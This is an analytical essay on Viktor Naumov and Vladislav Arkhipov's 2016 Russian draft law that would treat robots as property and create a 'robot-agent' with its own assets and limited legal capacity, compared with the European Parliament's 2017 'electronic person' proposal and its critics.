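# Viktor Naumov on the legal status of robots and AI systems

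## Persons and things in Russian law, and robots as property

Viktor Naumov is a Russian scholar of information law who wrote the country's first draft law on robotics with Vladislav Arkhipov. According to the author notes in Arkhipov and Naumov's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in the Context of Law* (2017), he was then a partner at the international law firm Dentons, where he headed the Russian practice in intellectual property, IT and telecommunications. He was also an associate professor at St Petersburg State University and a senior researcher at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He was still at the Institute in 2025, as a principal researcher, according to his author note in *Development of the Ideas of the UNESCO Charter* (Naumov, 2025), an article on preserving digital heritage. In June 2026 the legal news agency RAPSI, in *Digital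 Legislation Needs to Be Systematised and Codified* (2026), named him as a professor of information law and digital technologies at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. It is less clear whether he still practises at a law firm. *Design and Automation of Business Processes for Technology Rights Management* (Naumov, 2024) lists him as managing partner of the St Petersburg office of the firm Nextons, but his 2025 author note does not mention the firm.

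Searches for Naumov's work may turn up publications that don't exist. In the 2025 article, he lists publications that AI systems invented and credited to him, which he found through the Russian citation database eLibrary. One is a supposed 2017 paper on the legal personality of artificial intelligence, with a co-author called "Arklyupov".

The draft dates from December 2016. Dentons prepared it for Grishin Robotics, a company that invests in robotics, and the draft had no official standing. Australasian Lawyer, a trade publication, reported that the Russian government aimed to enact it early in 2017. But Arkhipov and Naumov describe it as a starting point for discussion and say that lawmakers could not use the text as written.

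They ask who holds the rights and duties that result when a machine acts without full human control. They cite a robotic arm that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, and a Tesla that crashed on Autopilot and killed its driver. Somebody has to bear the loss after such an accident. The same question comes up when nothing goes wrong. If a machine orders a crate of apples, somebody must own the apples and owe the price.

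### Subjects and objects

Russian private law is based on a division between subjects of law, who can hold rights and duties, and objects of rights, which subjects own, use or trade. A woman who sells her dacha is a subject, while the dacha and her cat are objects. In the lecture slides *A Challenge to Law in the Digital Transformation of Society* (dated 2014), Naumov lists "person" and "thing" among the categories long regarded in law as unshakeable, and adds that they are ceasing to be so in this century.

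Legal entities, as well as human beings, can be subjects of law. A neighbourhood bakery that trades as a limited liability company (in Russian, an OOO), for example, owns its ovens, signs its lease in its own name and pays its debts from its separate property, which belongs to the company and not to its founders. Arkhipov and Naumov drew on the fiction theory of legal entities, which holds that the legal order creates them. If legislators could create one kind of artificial subject, they could presumably create another, though the theory is not itself a reason to do so.

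Legal personality is the quality of being a subject of law. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties, and its scope varies. A newborn in Russia can inherit a flat but can't sell it herself until many years later. A Russian bank can own buildings and make contracts, but the law bars it from manufacturing and from trading in goods.

"Quasi-subject" is a looser term, which the Civil Code does not define. It refers to something that has part of a subject's legal position but is not fully recognized as a subject. A rough comparison is the unit investment fund, which Russian banks sell to savers. The fund has its own name and assets, and the manager uses those assets to pay debts that arise in running it, but it is not a legal entity and the management company signs everything. Arkhipov and Naumov point to a 2016 article by E. N. Iriskina and K. O. Belyakov that already discussed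 the robot as a quasi-subject in connection with liability for harm.

The concept of a "source of increased danger" also matters for robots. Under the Civil Code's general rule, whoever causes harm must pay for it unless they prove that they were not at fault. Article 1079 removes that defence when the harm comes from a source of increased danger, a category that covers cars, high-voltage electricity, explosives, building work and similar activities and things. Suppose the brakes of a well-maintained car fail and it hits a cyclist. The car's possessor must pay despite having done nothing wrong, except in narrow cases, chiefly where the cause was force majeure or the victim's own intent. The possessor need not be the owner. If a plumber leases a van for a year and drives it himself, he, rather than the leasing company, is liable for any harm it causes during that year.

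### The robot as a thing

In the draft, Arkhipov and Naumov define a robot as "a device able to act, determine its actions and assess their consequences", using information from its surroundings and without full human control. Since only full control is excluded, a machine whose remote operator has an emergency stop button can still qualify. The requirement to assess consequences is harder to meet, and a factory arm that repeats one fixed movement would probably fail it.

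The two lawyers recognise that the line is not sharp. They write that the most complex program-controlled machine tools hardly differ in principle from robots. They wanted new rules because machine tools work in factories, which are physically and legally closed to outsiders, whereas robots were about to spread into other parts of life.

Proposed Article 138 would apply the general rules on property to robots, except where the Code, another statute or a regulation provides otherwise. An owner could therefore sell a robot, lease it, pledge it for a loan or leave it to someone in a will. The article falls among the Code's provisions on objects of rights and takes a number left vacant when the old Article 138, on intellectual property, lapsed in 2008.

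The exception in that rule covers the "robot-agent", a robot of a registered model that its owner has publicly declared to be taking part in civil commerce. A robot-agent would have limited legal capacity of its own. Until both the registration and the declaration are made, a robot's actions count as those of its possessor. For example, if a café leases a robot and the robot accepts a delivery of milk, the café is treated as having accepted it.

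Article 138 also prohibits anyone who builds, services or operates a civilian robot from putting into its hardware or software any function knowingly intended to harm people or otherwise break Russian law. The ban does not cover military robots or, because of the word "knowingly", functions that turn out to be dangerous unintentionally. The article itself sets no penalty. It also has no exception for self-defence, so a guard robot with pepper spray would seem to be banned even where a human guard could lawfully carry the same spray. The omission may be an oversight, which would be unsurprising in a text written to start a discussion.

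Arkhipov and Naumov would add a fourth paragraph to Article 1079 to cover accidents. A robot would be a source of increased danger if its design or the settings of its information system make its actions more likely to cause harm because full human control is impossible.

The draft defines robots as lacking full human control, so the test depends on whether that lack makes harm more likely. A robot vacuum cleaner would hardly qualify, while a half-tonne machine that moves among shoppers probably would. But the draft has no baseline for "more likely". A self-driving lorry might cause fewer accidents than one driven by a tired human, and its maker could argue that the absence of a driver had lowered the risk. The argument would not help the lorry's possessor much, because Article 1079 already covers vehicles. The new paragraph would matter most for machines not previously classed as dangerous.

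### Programs without a body

Arkhipov and Naumov exclude some autonomous software from the draft's rules on robots. These programs can act, choose their actions and assess the consequences without full human control, but they are not part of the information system of a separate device made, at least in part, to carry out physical actions autonomously.

The rules plainly cover a delivery robot on a Moscow pavement, because it is a device that picks its route from what its cameras detect and stops when it predicts a collision. They also cover the program that steers it. This may be true even if the program runs in a data centre miles away, because the two lawyers planned for a later statute to deal with robots' remote and distributed information systems. If the robot knocks over a pedestrian and a court finds that it meets the new test in Article 1079, its possessor pays regardless of fault.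 Otherwise the general rule applies, and the possessor pays unless they prove that they were not at fault.

A program that tracks a bakery's stock of flour, compares suppliers and places orders may satisfy every behavioural part of the definition. But it has no body, so none of the draft's rules on robots apply to it, including the rule that attributes a robot's actions to its possessor.

In *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues (2021) see a risk that a court would refuse to recognise a deal struck by two AI systems with no human involved. Article 153 of the Civil Code defines transactions as actions of citizens and legal entities, and Article 420 defines a contract as an agreement between two or more persons. Naumov and his colleagues think that when a program follows a fixed algorithm,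 the user's will can be found in the choice to set it up and run it. That is harder to say of a system that learns and goes beyond its original instructions.

Arkhipov and Naumov mention the view that robotics for the first time combines the problems of data processing with the possibility of physical harm. A program without a device cannot run anyone over, which is a good reason to limit the new paragraph of Article 1079 to devices. But it is a poor reason to limit rules about contracts in the same way, since a program does not need a body to buy flour. Arkhipov and Naumov also note a prediction that the difference between robots and AI agents in general will fade as the technology develops. In 2021, they and two other colleagues published a definition of artificial intelligence that does not require a device, and Naumov repeats it in his 2025 article. It refers to an information system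 whose results people cannot predict, because the system works out for itself how to solve the tasks they set it.

### The comparison with animals

Australasian Lawyer wrote that under the draft, robots could be property in much the way that animals can. The wording of the Civil Code supports this comparison. Under the existing Article 137, the general rules on property apply to animals except where the law provides otherwise, and the proposed Article 138 contains almost the same sentence about robots.

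Article 137 then protects animals from their owners by forbidding cruel treatment, while proposed Article 138 forbids robot functions meant to hurt people.

In the 2021 report, Naumov and colleagues observe that robots and animals can both act independently of their owners, perceive their surroundings and adjust their behaviour in response. They offer this comparison as one of several models for deciding who pays when an AI system causes harm. Others include employers' liability for employees and parents' liability for children, who, like AI systems, are somewhat unpredictable and learn from those around them. Arkhipov and Naumov do not make the argument from animals in their 2017 article.

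The comparison between robots and animals has some merit as a model of liability. A dog owner chose to keep the dog, benefits from it and is better placed than a passer-by to restrain it, and most of this is also true of someone who runs a delivery robot. But the comparison would be of limited use to a Russian court, because the Civil Code has no separate article on harm done by animals. The owner of a dog that bites is normally liable under the general rule and can avoid liability by disproving fault. A victim of a dangerous robot would do better under Article 1079.

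Robots also differ from animals in ways that matter for liability. Nobody programs a dog, and although its owner may train it badly, no company can change the behaviour of ten thousand dogs overnight with a faulty update. Machine learning narrows this difference a little, since a robot that has learned from data may surprise its developers as a dog surprises its owner. But even a robot that learns from data has a manufacturer. When a defect in a robot causes an injury, there is a company to pursue as well as the possessor, and a rule that held only the possessor liable would exempt that company.

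Comparing robots to animals does not help with contracts. A dog can carry a newspaper home from the kiosk, but no one thinks the dog bought it or negotiated the price. Machines already exchange offers and acceptances, and the law on animals has no rules on whom these bind.

Naumov and colleagues compare how robots and animals behave, but they infer from this only who should compensate the victim, not that robots deserve protection. The ban on cruelty to animals in Article 137 rests on their ability to feel emotions and physical suffering, which Russia's 2018 law on the treatment of animals recognizes. Under proposed Article 138, an owner could wipe a robot's memory or sell the robot for scrap without wronging it. Protection also doesn't turn an object into a legal subject. Russian law protects a cat from cruelty and still lets its owner sell it, whereas the robot-agent would have had some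 legal capacity but no protection from its owner.

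## The robot-agent: a machine with its own property and limited legal capacity

Grishin Robotics commissioned the draft from Dentons. The firm's founder, Dmitry Grishin, chaired the board of the Russian internet company Mail.Ru. Some press coverage made the draft sound like a government bill. TheLawyerMag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that a law firm had "helped a government draft regulations", although it also names Grishin Robotics as the client. *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, 2018) calls the draft Dentons' own initiative. Gadzhiev was a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court at the time.

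Arkhipov and Naumov deliberately kept the draft simple. They amended only the Civil Code and planned a separate robotics statute for later, with matching changes to administrative and information law. As a result, many of the draft's articles leave important details to legislation not yet written.

### Becoming a robot-agent

The draft would add a Chapter 5.1 to the Civil Code, at the end of the part on persons, just before the part on objects. The chapter's first article, 127.1, describes a robot-agent in almost the same words that Article 48 uses for a legal entity. A robot-agent has separate property, answers for its obligations with that property, and can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name. Unlike a legal entity, which can sue and be sued, a robot-agent could take part in civil proceedings only where a law provides for it.

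Suppose Olga owns a robot coffee cart that drives itself around a park, sells coffee, and orders its own beans and milk. Before the cart can trade in its own name, its manufacturer must enter the model in a state register, and Olga must publicly announce that her cart has started work as a robot-agent. Registration is voluntary, and if the manufacturer doesn't register the model, Olga cannot make her cart a robot-agent.

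The register lists models, not individual machines. A dairy that looked up the cart would learn that carts of this type can be robot-agents, but not whether Olga's is one or how much money it has. To find that out, it would need her announcement, and the draft leaves the form of the announcement to later legislation. If the state removes the model from the register, Olga becomes liable to outsiders for what the cart does, and Article 127.1 does not limit the amount.

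Article 127.2 deals with possessors. Olga might make a café the possessor by leasing it the cart under a written contract, which the parties must register with the state. Without such a contract, she counts as the possessor. Another robot-agent can also be the possessor. If a malfunction makes it impossible to establish who owns or possesses the cart, the role falls to the last human or legal entity whose position is not in doubt.

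### Trading and control

Under Article 127.4, the cart can also act as a representative, and its contracts then bind Olga instead of the cart. She has to announce this publicly, put an electronically signed record of the authority in the cart's information system, and let anyone about to contract with the cart see the limits of that authority. If she skips these steps, the cart acts on its own behalf. This default favours owners, since a dairy that doesn't check may be able to claim only against the cart's assets.

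Article 127.5 makes the cart's immediate possessor responsible for running it, unless the possessor and the owner agree otherwise. The rules on a legal entity's highest body, such as the general meeting of a company's members, apply by analogy. Olga changes a setting where a company's members would pass a resolution. For example, she might stop the cart from paying more than 90 roubles for a litre of milk. She may not alter the registered model. If she does, she must take the cart out of service until the register reflects the change. For a robot that learns, it is hard to distinguish a change of settings from an alteration to the model, because training on new data changes the robot's parameters and may also change what it can do.

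Article 127.6 confines robot-agents to the kinds of activity that the government allows. Olga's cart might be allowed to buy groceries but not to lend money. The government could also restrict what robot-agents do within an allowed activity, and impose other requirements on them and on the people who own, run or deal with them.

Under Article 127.7, a robot-agent looks after its own interests in trade, as far as its design permits. The robot must have an emergency alert for legal conflicts that its software cannot resolve. Suppose the cart rejects a delivery of milk as sour and the driver insists that it is fresh. The driver can trigger the alert, which stops dealings between the dairy and the cart until a human or legal entity that owns or possesses the cart steps in. Anyone who triggers the alert without good reason must pay for the resulting losses, a rule that may deter people with honest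 doubts.

Only the owner, who must be a human or a legal entity, can represent the robot-agent in court or before any other body that requires a human being. A café that leases the cart and runs it every day could not represent it, even if only the café's staff knew what had happened.

### Who pays when a robot-agent causes a loss

Suppose the cart holds 500,000 roubles and causes a loss of 800,000. Olga both owns and runs it, so she is also its possessor. The most natural reading of Article 127.3 and the proposed addition to Article 1079 gives the following results.

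| Cause of the loss | Who pays | What the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The cart breaks a contract made in its own name | The cart, from its separate property | 500,000 roubles |
| The cart injures a pedestrian, and counts as a source of increased danger | Olga, from her own assets | 800,000 roubles |
| A manufacturing defect causes the loss, and Olga proves it | The manufacturer, regardless of fault | 800,000 roubles |

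Suppose the broken contract was for a year's supply of coffee beans. The addition to Article 1079 excludes deals that a robot-agent makes in its own name, so the roaster can claim only against the cart's money and loses 300,000 roubles. If the cart had acted as Olga's representative, she would have owed the full amount.

The draft is unclear about what belongs to the cart. Article 127.1 gives a robot-agent separate property, but Article 127.3 makes owners and possessors liable up to the value of property they own and have handed over to the robot-agent to possess or use. Perhaps Olga put in 200,000 roubles and the cart earned the other 300,000 selling coffee. If the earnings belong to the cart, the roaster can claim all 500,000. If they legally belong to Olga, they may not count towards the liability limit, because she never handed them over, and her personal creditors might also have a claim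 to them. The roaster may also be unable to seize the cart itself, which could be worth more than the cash. The draft also has no rule preventing Olga from emptying the account the day before the roaster makes a claim.

The injured pedestrian does better, because Article 127.3 applies Article 1079 to cases of increased danger, and Article 1079 has no limit tied to the robot's assets. Olga should therefore have to pay the full 800,000 roubles even if she did nothing wrong. But the cart may be too light and slow to count as dangerous. Article 127.3 makes the possessor liable whenever liability stems from the robot's nature as property, "including" cases of increased danger, but it refers only to Article 1079, which would not apply if the cart isn't dangerous. A court would then have to choose between the Code's general rule, under which Olga pays in full unless she proves she was not at fault,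 and the 500,000-rouble limit.

Article 127.3 also gives owners and possessors a defence that Article 1079 does not. They escape liability if they prove that it arose from the actions of the robot's developer, manufacturer or servicer. The pedestrian, who could otherwise have claimed from Olga, might then have to bring a new claim against a foreign manufacturer.

Robot-agents that possess other robot-agents create a bigger gap. Olga might own a second robot-agent that looks after the depot, holds 10,000 roubles and leases the cart from her. If the cart then hits the pedestrian, the depot robot is the cart's possessor. The addition to Article 1079 makes the depot robot liable without fault, but Olga's liability for it seems to stop at the 10,000 roubles she gave it. The draft itself does not prevent this arrangement, though a court could treat it as an abuse of rights.

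If a manufacturing defect caused the loss, the main difficulty is proving it. Olga pays according to the other rules unless she shows that the manufacturer was responsible. If she does, the manufacturer is liable regardless of fault, apparently without limit. The Code already imposes liability without fault for defects in goods bought for consumer use, so the new rule would matter most for robots that businesses buy. The draft does not specify how a developer, a manufacturer and a repair firm should divide the loss if each blames the others. It also does not specify whether something a robot learned after its sale results from its developer's "actions". If so, the defence could cover most of a learning robot's mistakes.

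Olga chose the figure of 500,000 roubles in this example. The draft sets no minimum assets for a robot-agent and requires no insurance, although the government could perhaps demand both under its power to impose other requirements. A Russian limited liability company can start with only 10,000 roubles, so a legal minimum might not help much. But a company's creditors can consult its accounts and use insolvency law against the people who control it, and the draft has no equivalent of either.

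Amelin, Channov and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation of Legal Personality*, propose a stricter arrangement. Each robot, or each series of robots, would have its own insurance fund, sized according to the robot's design, uses and how well people can control it. The manufacturer or owner would pay into the fund before anyone could switch the robot on, and would top it up after each payout. This would have protected the roaster far better than the draft does, though it is not obvious how to calculate the right sum for a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict.

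### The argument from legal entities

Arkhipov and Naumov do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to three premises:

1. The legal order creates legal entities (the fiction theory).
2. The legal order can therefore create other persons with limited capacity.
3. Creating them is useful where machines trade.

The two lawyers write that the legal personality of robots is probably not yet a pressing practical question, and they leave open whether it makes sense to give robot-agents limited legal capacity at all.

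Gadzhiev and Voinikanis offer the best support for extending legal personality from companies to other artificial entities. Roman jurists called a person *persona*, which meant a mask, and they did not equate the mask with the human being who wore it. Some legal systems have since treated things without minds as persons, including ships and Hindu idols, and in 2000 the Supreme Court of India did the same for the Sikh scripture. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis conclude that whether to grant robots legal personality is a practical question, to be settled by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks.

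Their reading of the draft is less convincing because they take robot-agents to be fairly simple trading programs of a kind businesses have used for decades. Most trading software has no body, so it could never become a robot-agent under the draft.

### Whether a legal person needs a will

Arkhipov and Naumov discussed will in a second 2017 article, published in the law journal *Zakon* (no. 5, pp. 157–170). Its argument is available here only through brief accounts in later works. Rybin reports in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law* (2025) that they modelled the robot's status on legal entities because these are also fictions. Uvarkin adds in *Autonomy of the Person and Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that they distinguished a legal entity, which is an intellectual construct, from a robot, which is a program built into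 a piece of property.

According to Amelin and colleagues, Arkhipov and Naumov considered emotions an indispensable sign of legal personality. By emotions they reportedly meant an ability to experience rights and duties as dependent on each other. If they intended this as a strict requirement, it would be hard to reconcile with the robot-agent. None of these accounts covers whether they thought a robot could have a will. In the article that contains the draft, they treat machines with a will as a matter for the future, familiar mainly from science fiction, so they presumably meant the robot-agent to work without a will.

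Several critics think the comparison with companies fails here. Channov (2022), in *Robot (Artificial Intelligence System) as a Subject (Quasi-Subject) of Law*, accepts that a state can call anything a subject of law, but argues that it cannot create a will by decree. A company's will is an abstraction from the wills of human beings, and a robot has no such source. Uvarkin bases the same point on Article 53 of the Civil Code, under which a legal entity acts through its bodies. He argues that a company's decisions ultimately come from people, however complicated the company is. He does not think the skill of modern AI systems changes this. When two chatbots developed their own language while negotiating, they were still carrying out the task their developers had set, whereas refusing it might have been a sign of autonomy.

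Article 127.5 of the draft partly answers the critics. Olga decides that the cart will trade and sets its limits, much as a company's members decide its general policy, so a human will is behind the robot-agent too. Nobody decides on a particular crate of milk, but companies already use software to reorder stock, and they normally cannot disown an order just because no employee looked at it. The critics are right that a robot does not form a will as a board of directors does, but that alone does not prevent the law from attributing the robot's contracts to a separate fund under Olga's control.

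Channov's disagreement with the draft is largely about what to call the robot-agent, since the draft gives it only limited capacity. He distinguishes will as an expression of self-awareness, which today's robots lack, from will as the ability to set and reach goals, which many existing systems arguably have. On the second view, even full personality would be possible, but he sees no advantage in it over the status of a quasi-subject. He thinks legislators can give a quasi-subject most of a subject's formal attributes, including property and liability.

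### Companies, slaves and other models

Rybin doubts that AI falls within the Civil Code's concept of a legal entity just because both are fictions. He finds the model reasonable, though, if "legal person" has a wider meaning than an organisation. The draft can meet his objection about the Civil Code, because it puts robot-agents in a separate chapter and borrows rules on legal entities only where they fit.

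As an alternative, Rybin turns to the Roman law of slavery. A slave was legally property but could manage a *peculium*, a fund that the master set aside from the household's assets. Slaves made contracts with it, and creditors sued the master, whose liability was generally limited to the value of the fund. The comparison is uncomfortable because slaves were human beings, and the law wronged them by treating them as things. As a legal device, however, the *peculium* resembles Article 127.3 more closely than a company does. Like a master, Olga hands over a fund, keeps control of the machine, and is liable for its contracts up to the value of what she handed over.

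Rybin would still prefer to place liability on producers, who have more control over the technology than its users. The draft partly does this by making developers and manufacturers liable without fault, but only after the owner or possessor proves they were responsible.

### Whether personality shields owners

The case for the robot-agent is weakest on its usefulness. Uvarkin argues that it would do nothing a company cannot already do. If Olga wants to keep the cart's debts separate from her own, she can set up a company and have it buy the cart. A new kind of person would only free the people who develop and run AI systems from liability for the harm they cause. Anisimov (2026), in *Legal Personality of Robots*, similarly worries that people could use a robot's legal personality to avoid liability, leaving victims unpaid because the robot, a "digital scapegoat", has no assets.

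The draft handles accidents better than these critics acknowledge. It makes the possessor of a dangerous robot liable for the harm it causes, and manufacturers liable without fault. Uvarkin's alternative can protect an owner more. If a company with 500,000 roubles owned and ran the cart, the injured pedestrian would normally have a claim only against the company, and could be left 300,000 short. Under the draft, Olga would owe the whole sum if she ran the cart herself. She could get around this rule by putting a company between herself and a robot-agent, or by using the chain of two robot-agents.

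The objection is much stronger for contracts, where the purpose of the arrangement is to limit Olga's liability. The roaster chose to deal with the cart, as suppliers choose to deal with small companies, and could have asked for payment in advance. But that is a fair answer only if the roaster can find out what the cart owns, and the draft gives it no right to this information. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, who are otherwise sympathetic to the idea, doubt that a robot needs to be a subject of law if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. They suggest compulsory registration of robots and compulsory liability insurance, neither of which is in the draft.

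## The European Parliament's electronic person compared with the robot-agent

On 16 February 2017, about two months after Arkhipov and Naumov wrote their draft, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It became known for the idea of "electronic persons", robots that would themselves be responsible for the damage they cause. That idea appears only in the last item of a list of options that Parliament wanted the European Commission to study, and the resolution did not create the status.

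Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. Dentons explained in a note on the resolution that the Commission could respond by drafting a directive and would have to give reasons if it refused.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is mainly about accidents. Existing rules work when a victim can trace a robot's act to a person, such as the manufacturer or the owner, who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Parliament doubted that these rules would be enough for robots that learn from experience and so behave in ways nobody foresaw.

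Parliament overstated the problem with contracts when it claimed that machines able to choose their counterparts and negotiate terms make the traditional rules "inapplicable". Gadzhiev and Voinikanis cite a 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts, whose official commentary treats what a computer generates as the act of the person on whose behalf it operates. According to the commentary, later systems can be expected to learn and to change their original instructions. That would make the rule harder to justify, but a court could still apply it.

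Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions", such as:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as with cars;
- a compensation fund for damage that insurance does not cover;
- limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund or joins in taking out insurance;
- either one fund for all smart autonomous robots or a fund for each category, with one-off or periodic contributions;
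- an individual registration number linking each robot to its fund;
- "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons.

Only the last option makes the robot a person. Limiting owners' liability if they pay into a fund would give them much of what they might want from a robot-agent, without creating a new kind of person. It would also be better for victims than the Russian draft, which lets owners limit their liability for contracts by handing over any sum, however small.

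Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human. In an annex, it set out what the directive should contain, including compulsory insurance and a fund to supplement it. Parliament did not ask for electronic persons in the annex.

### How the idea shrank before the vote

The Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux steered the file through Parliament, and her first draft went further than the adopted text. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations" and did not defer them to the long term. She also asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a category of their own. Parliament removed the list of existing categories but kept the question of whether to create a new one.

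The compensation fund Delvaux proposed would have closely resembled the robot-agent's separate property. Besides paying victims, it could have made investments and received donations and payments for the robot's services. Parliament deleted those functions, but the adopted text still says that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, without a matching "but also".

Parliament also reversed Delvaux's rule on autonomy. She had written that the more autonomous a robot is, the lower other people's responsibility should be. In the adopted version, greater autonomy or learning capability means greater responsibility for the robot's trainer. This weakens the main argument for an electronic person, which is that no human can be held responsible for a highly autonomous machine.

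Even the weakened wording met opposition. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis quote the debate before the vote, in which the French member Gilles Lebreton objected that personality would relieve manufacturers and users of responsibility. Delvaux replied that the report only asked for a study, and said she was surprised that Parliament refused to discuss ideas already published.

### Whether the Russian authors knew the European draft

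Arkhipov and Naumov could easily have known about Delvaux's report. It is dated 31 May 2016, more than six months before their draft, and the press covered it internationally. Fortune published a Reuters story about it, *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), on 21 June.

There is no good evidence that Arkhipov and Naumov used the European Parliament's resolution. The article in which they published their draft does not mention the Parliament in its text or references, although they consulted their online sources in July 2017, nearly five months after the resolution. For foreign ideas about robots they relied mostly on American scholars, including Ryan Calo, Jack Balkin and Peter Asaro. The similarities between the two proposals are also weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone who models a robot on a company will probably arrive at a register and a separate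 pool of money.

### The two proposals side by side

| | Robot-agent | Electronic person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Draft articles for the Russian Civil Code, with no official standing | An option for the Commission to study |
| Which machines qualify | Robots of a registered model, designed to take part in trade | At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots |
| Who triggers the status | The manufacturer registers the model and the owner makes a public declaration | Open |
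| Main purpose | Owning property and making contracts | Compensating for harm, and possibly dealing with third parties |
| Source of money | The robot-agent's separate property | Open, though a compensation fund is another option on the list |
| Registration | Voluntary, by model | Open, though another option would give each robot a number linked to its fund |
| Who answers when the machine cannot pay | For contracts, the owner and possessor, up to the property they handed over. For harm by a dangerous robot, its possessor, without that limit | Open, though insurance or a fund might pay |

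The table makes the Russian draft look a little better than it is. The draft has more answers because it has its own articles, while the electronic person is one item in Parliament's list. But some of the draft's answers are poor, and Parliament was asking the Commission to find better ones.

The European ideas are clearly stronger on registration. The roaster who supplied Olga's coffee cart had no right to know what the cart owned. Under Parliament's option, anyone dealing with a robot could have learned what kind of fund backed it, who had contributed, and the limits of its liability for property damage. The roaster might still have gone unpaid, because a fund for damage does not obviously cover an unpaid bill. Delvaux's original fund, which would have received income from the robot's services, might have been able to pay one.

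The pedestrian's position is harder to compare. Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, the law must not restrict a victim's compensation merely because a robot caused the harm. An injured pedestrian with losses of 800,000 roubles could therefore claim the whole sum, but would recover at most 500,000 if the claim were only against an electronic person with that amount. The Russian draft avoids this shortfall if the cart counts as dangerous.

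Both proposals require a body, but Parliament's requirement is easier to meet. Its proposed definition of a smart robot mentions "at least a minor physical support", so a speaker that listens to a household and orders its groceries might qualify. The speaker would probably not meet the Russian definition, which requires a device meant for physical action. Neither definition requires the ability to learn, which Parliament listed as optional.

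### The 2018 open letter

The Commission began preparing a policy paper on AI and robotics, and opponents of electronic personality feared the Commission would adopt the idea. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018. In an appeal for signatures on the website of SIDO (2018), a technology trade fair in Lyon, she said she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk.

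By April, Euronews (2018) counted more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics, and UP' Magazine later reported 220. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction for exaggerated ideas of what robots could do. They still wanted European rules on robots and AI, but without creating a new kind of legal person.

Nevejans had made much the same case in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. She finished it before the Russian draft appeared, so the main European arguments against the robot-agent were already available when Arkhipov and Naumov were writing.

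The letter's signatories reject three models for a robot's legal status. They argue that the natural-person model would give robots human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with people's human rights. The legal-entity model requires human beings to represent and direct the legal person, and the signatories say that a robot has no such people behind it. They also object that a trust, an arrangement in English law by which one person manages property for another's benefit, would involve complex rules, leave liability unsettled and still require a human trustee to manage the robot.

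The first of these arguments does not apply to the Russian draft, since Chapter 5.1 of the Civil Code does not give anyone human rights. It hardly applies to the resolution either. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* fairly points out that Parliament raised questions about liability and did not present electronic personality as the best answer.

Arkhipov and Naumov modelled the robot-agent on a company, so the objection about legal entities is the one that matters for them, and they largely meet it in their draft. Olga directs her cart and represents it in court, just as the founder of a small company directs and represents the company.

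However, Article 127.2 allows one robot-agent to own another. If Olga's depot robot owned the coffee cart, the depot robot would normally run it, and nobody could represent the cart in court, because its owner would be neither a human nor a legal entity. In that case, the signatories would be right. The drafters could have closed this gap with one sentence requiring every robot-agent's owner to be a human or a legal entity.

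Ponomareva (2023), in *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, attacks the analogy by arguing that an AI system has no will separate from that of its developer, owner or user. This is nearly the opposite of the signatories' objection that a robot has no humans behind it. Her argument resembles that of Channov and Uvarkin, except that she says a company has a will of its own. It counts against the robot-agent only if every legal person needs such a will, which defenders of the fiction theory deny.

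She also argues that AI lacks the separate property and the individual legal identity that every subject of law has. Her point about property describes current law, which the draft would change. Her point about identity is stronger, because the state registers each company but the draft would register only robot models. The individual numbers in paragraph 59 would have solved this problem.

The letter's arguments about companies and trusts are hard to reconcile. The signatories reject the company model because a robot has no human behind it, and the trust model because a human would have to remain. The best reading is probably that if a human must take charge anyway, making the robot a person adds nothing. That is a serious objection, but it applies to companies too. A one-person company also has a human in charge, and people still find it useful because its debts are separate from the owner's.

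### A defender's reply

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis were responding to Nevejans's 2016 study, but their reply also counters most of the letter's arguments. They argue that legal personality is a role the law can assign for particular purposes and in particular relationships. A robot could therefore owe a debt without having a right to life, dignity or a pension. They consider her warning about Europe's humanist foundations exaggerated, and ask whether giving animals partial legal personality would undermine those foundations too.

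They also quote the American jurist Bryant Smith, who wrote in 1928 that making a ship a legal person gives the law an effective way to control the owner and other people, but does not change the ship's behaviour. On this view, having a human behind the machine does not weaken the defender's case, because the purpose of the legal person is to influence that human.

A ship, though, is valuable, and a creditor can have a court hold it in port until somebody pays. A robot-agent would need to give creditors a similar way to put pressure on its owner, and Olga's cart may not. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis show that a robot can be a legal person without being treated as human, but they don't show that making a robot-agent a legal person would lead its owner to behave any better.

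### What the EU did instead

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, rejected any legal status for robots in its opinion on AI of 31 May 2017. It argued that liability encourages makers to prevent harm, and that they would lose this incentive if liability passed to the robot. It also called the comparison with limited companies misplaced, because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. People do make a company's decisions, but they are often not liable for its debts.

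The secretariat of COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, also raised concerns about electronic persons when the Commission consulted on product liability. The Commission did not propose the status in its April 2018 paper on AI, and an expert group it had set up concluded in 2019 that giving autonomous systems legal personality was unnecessary.

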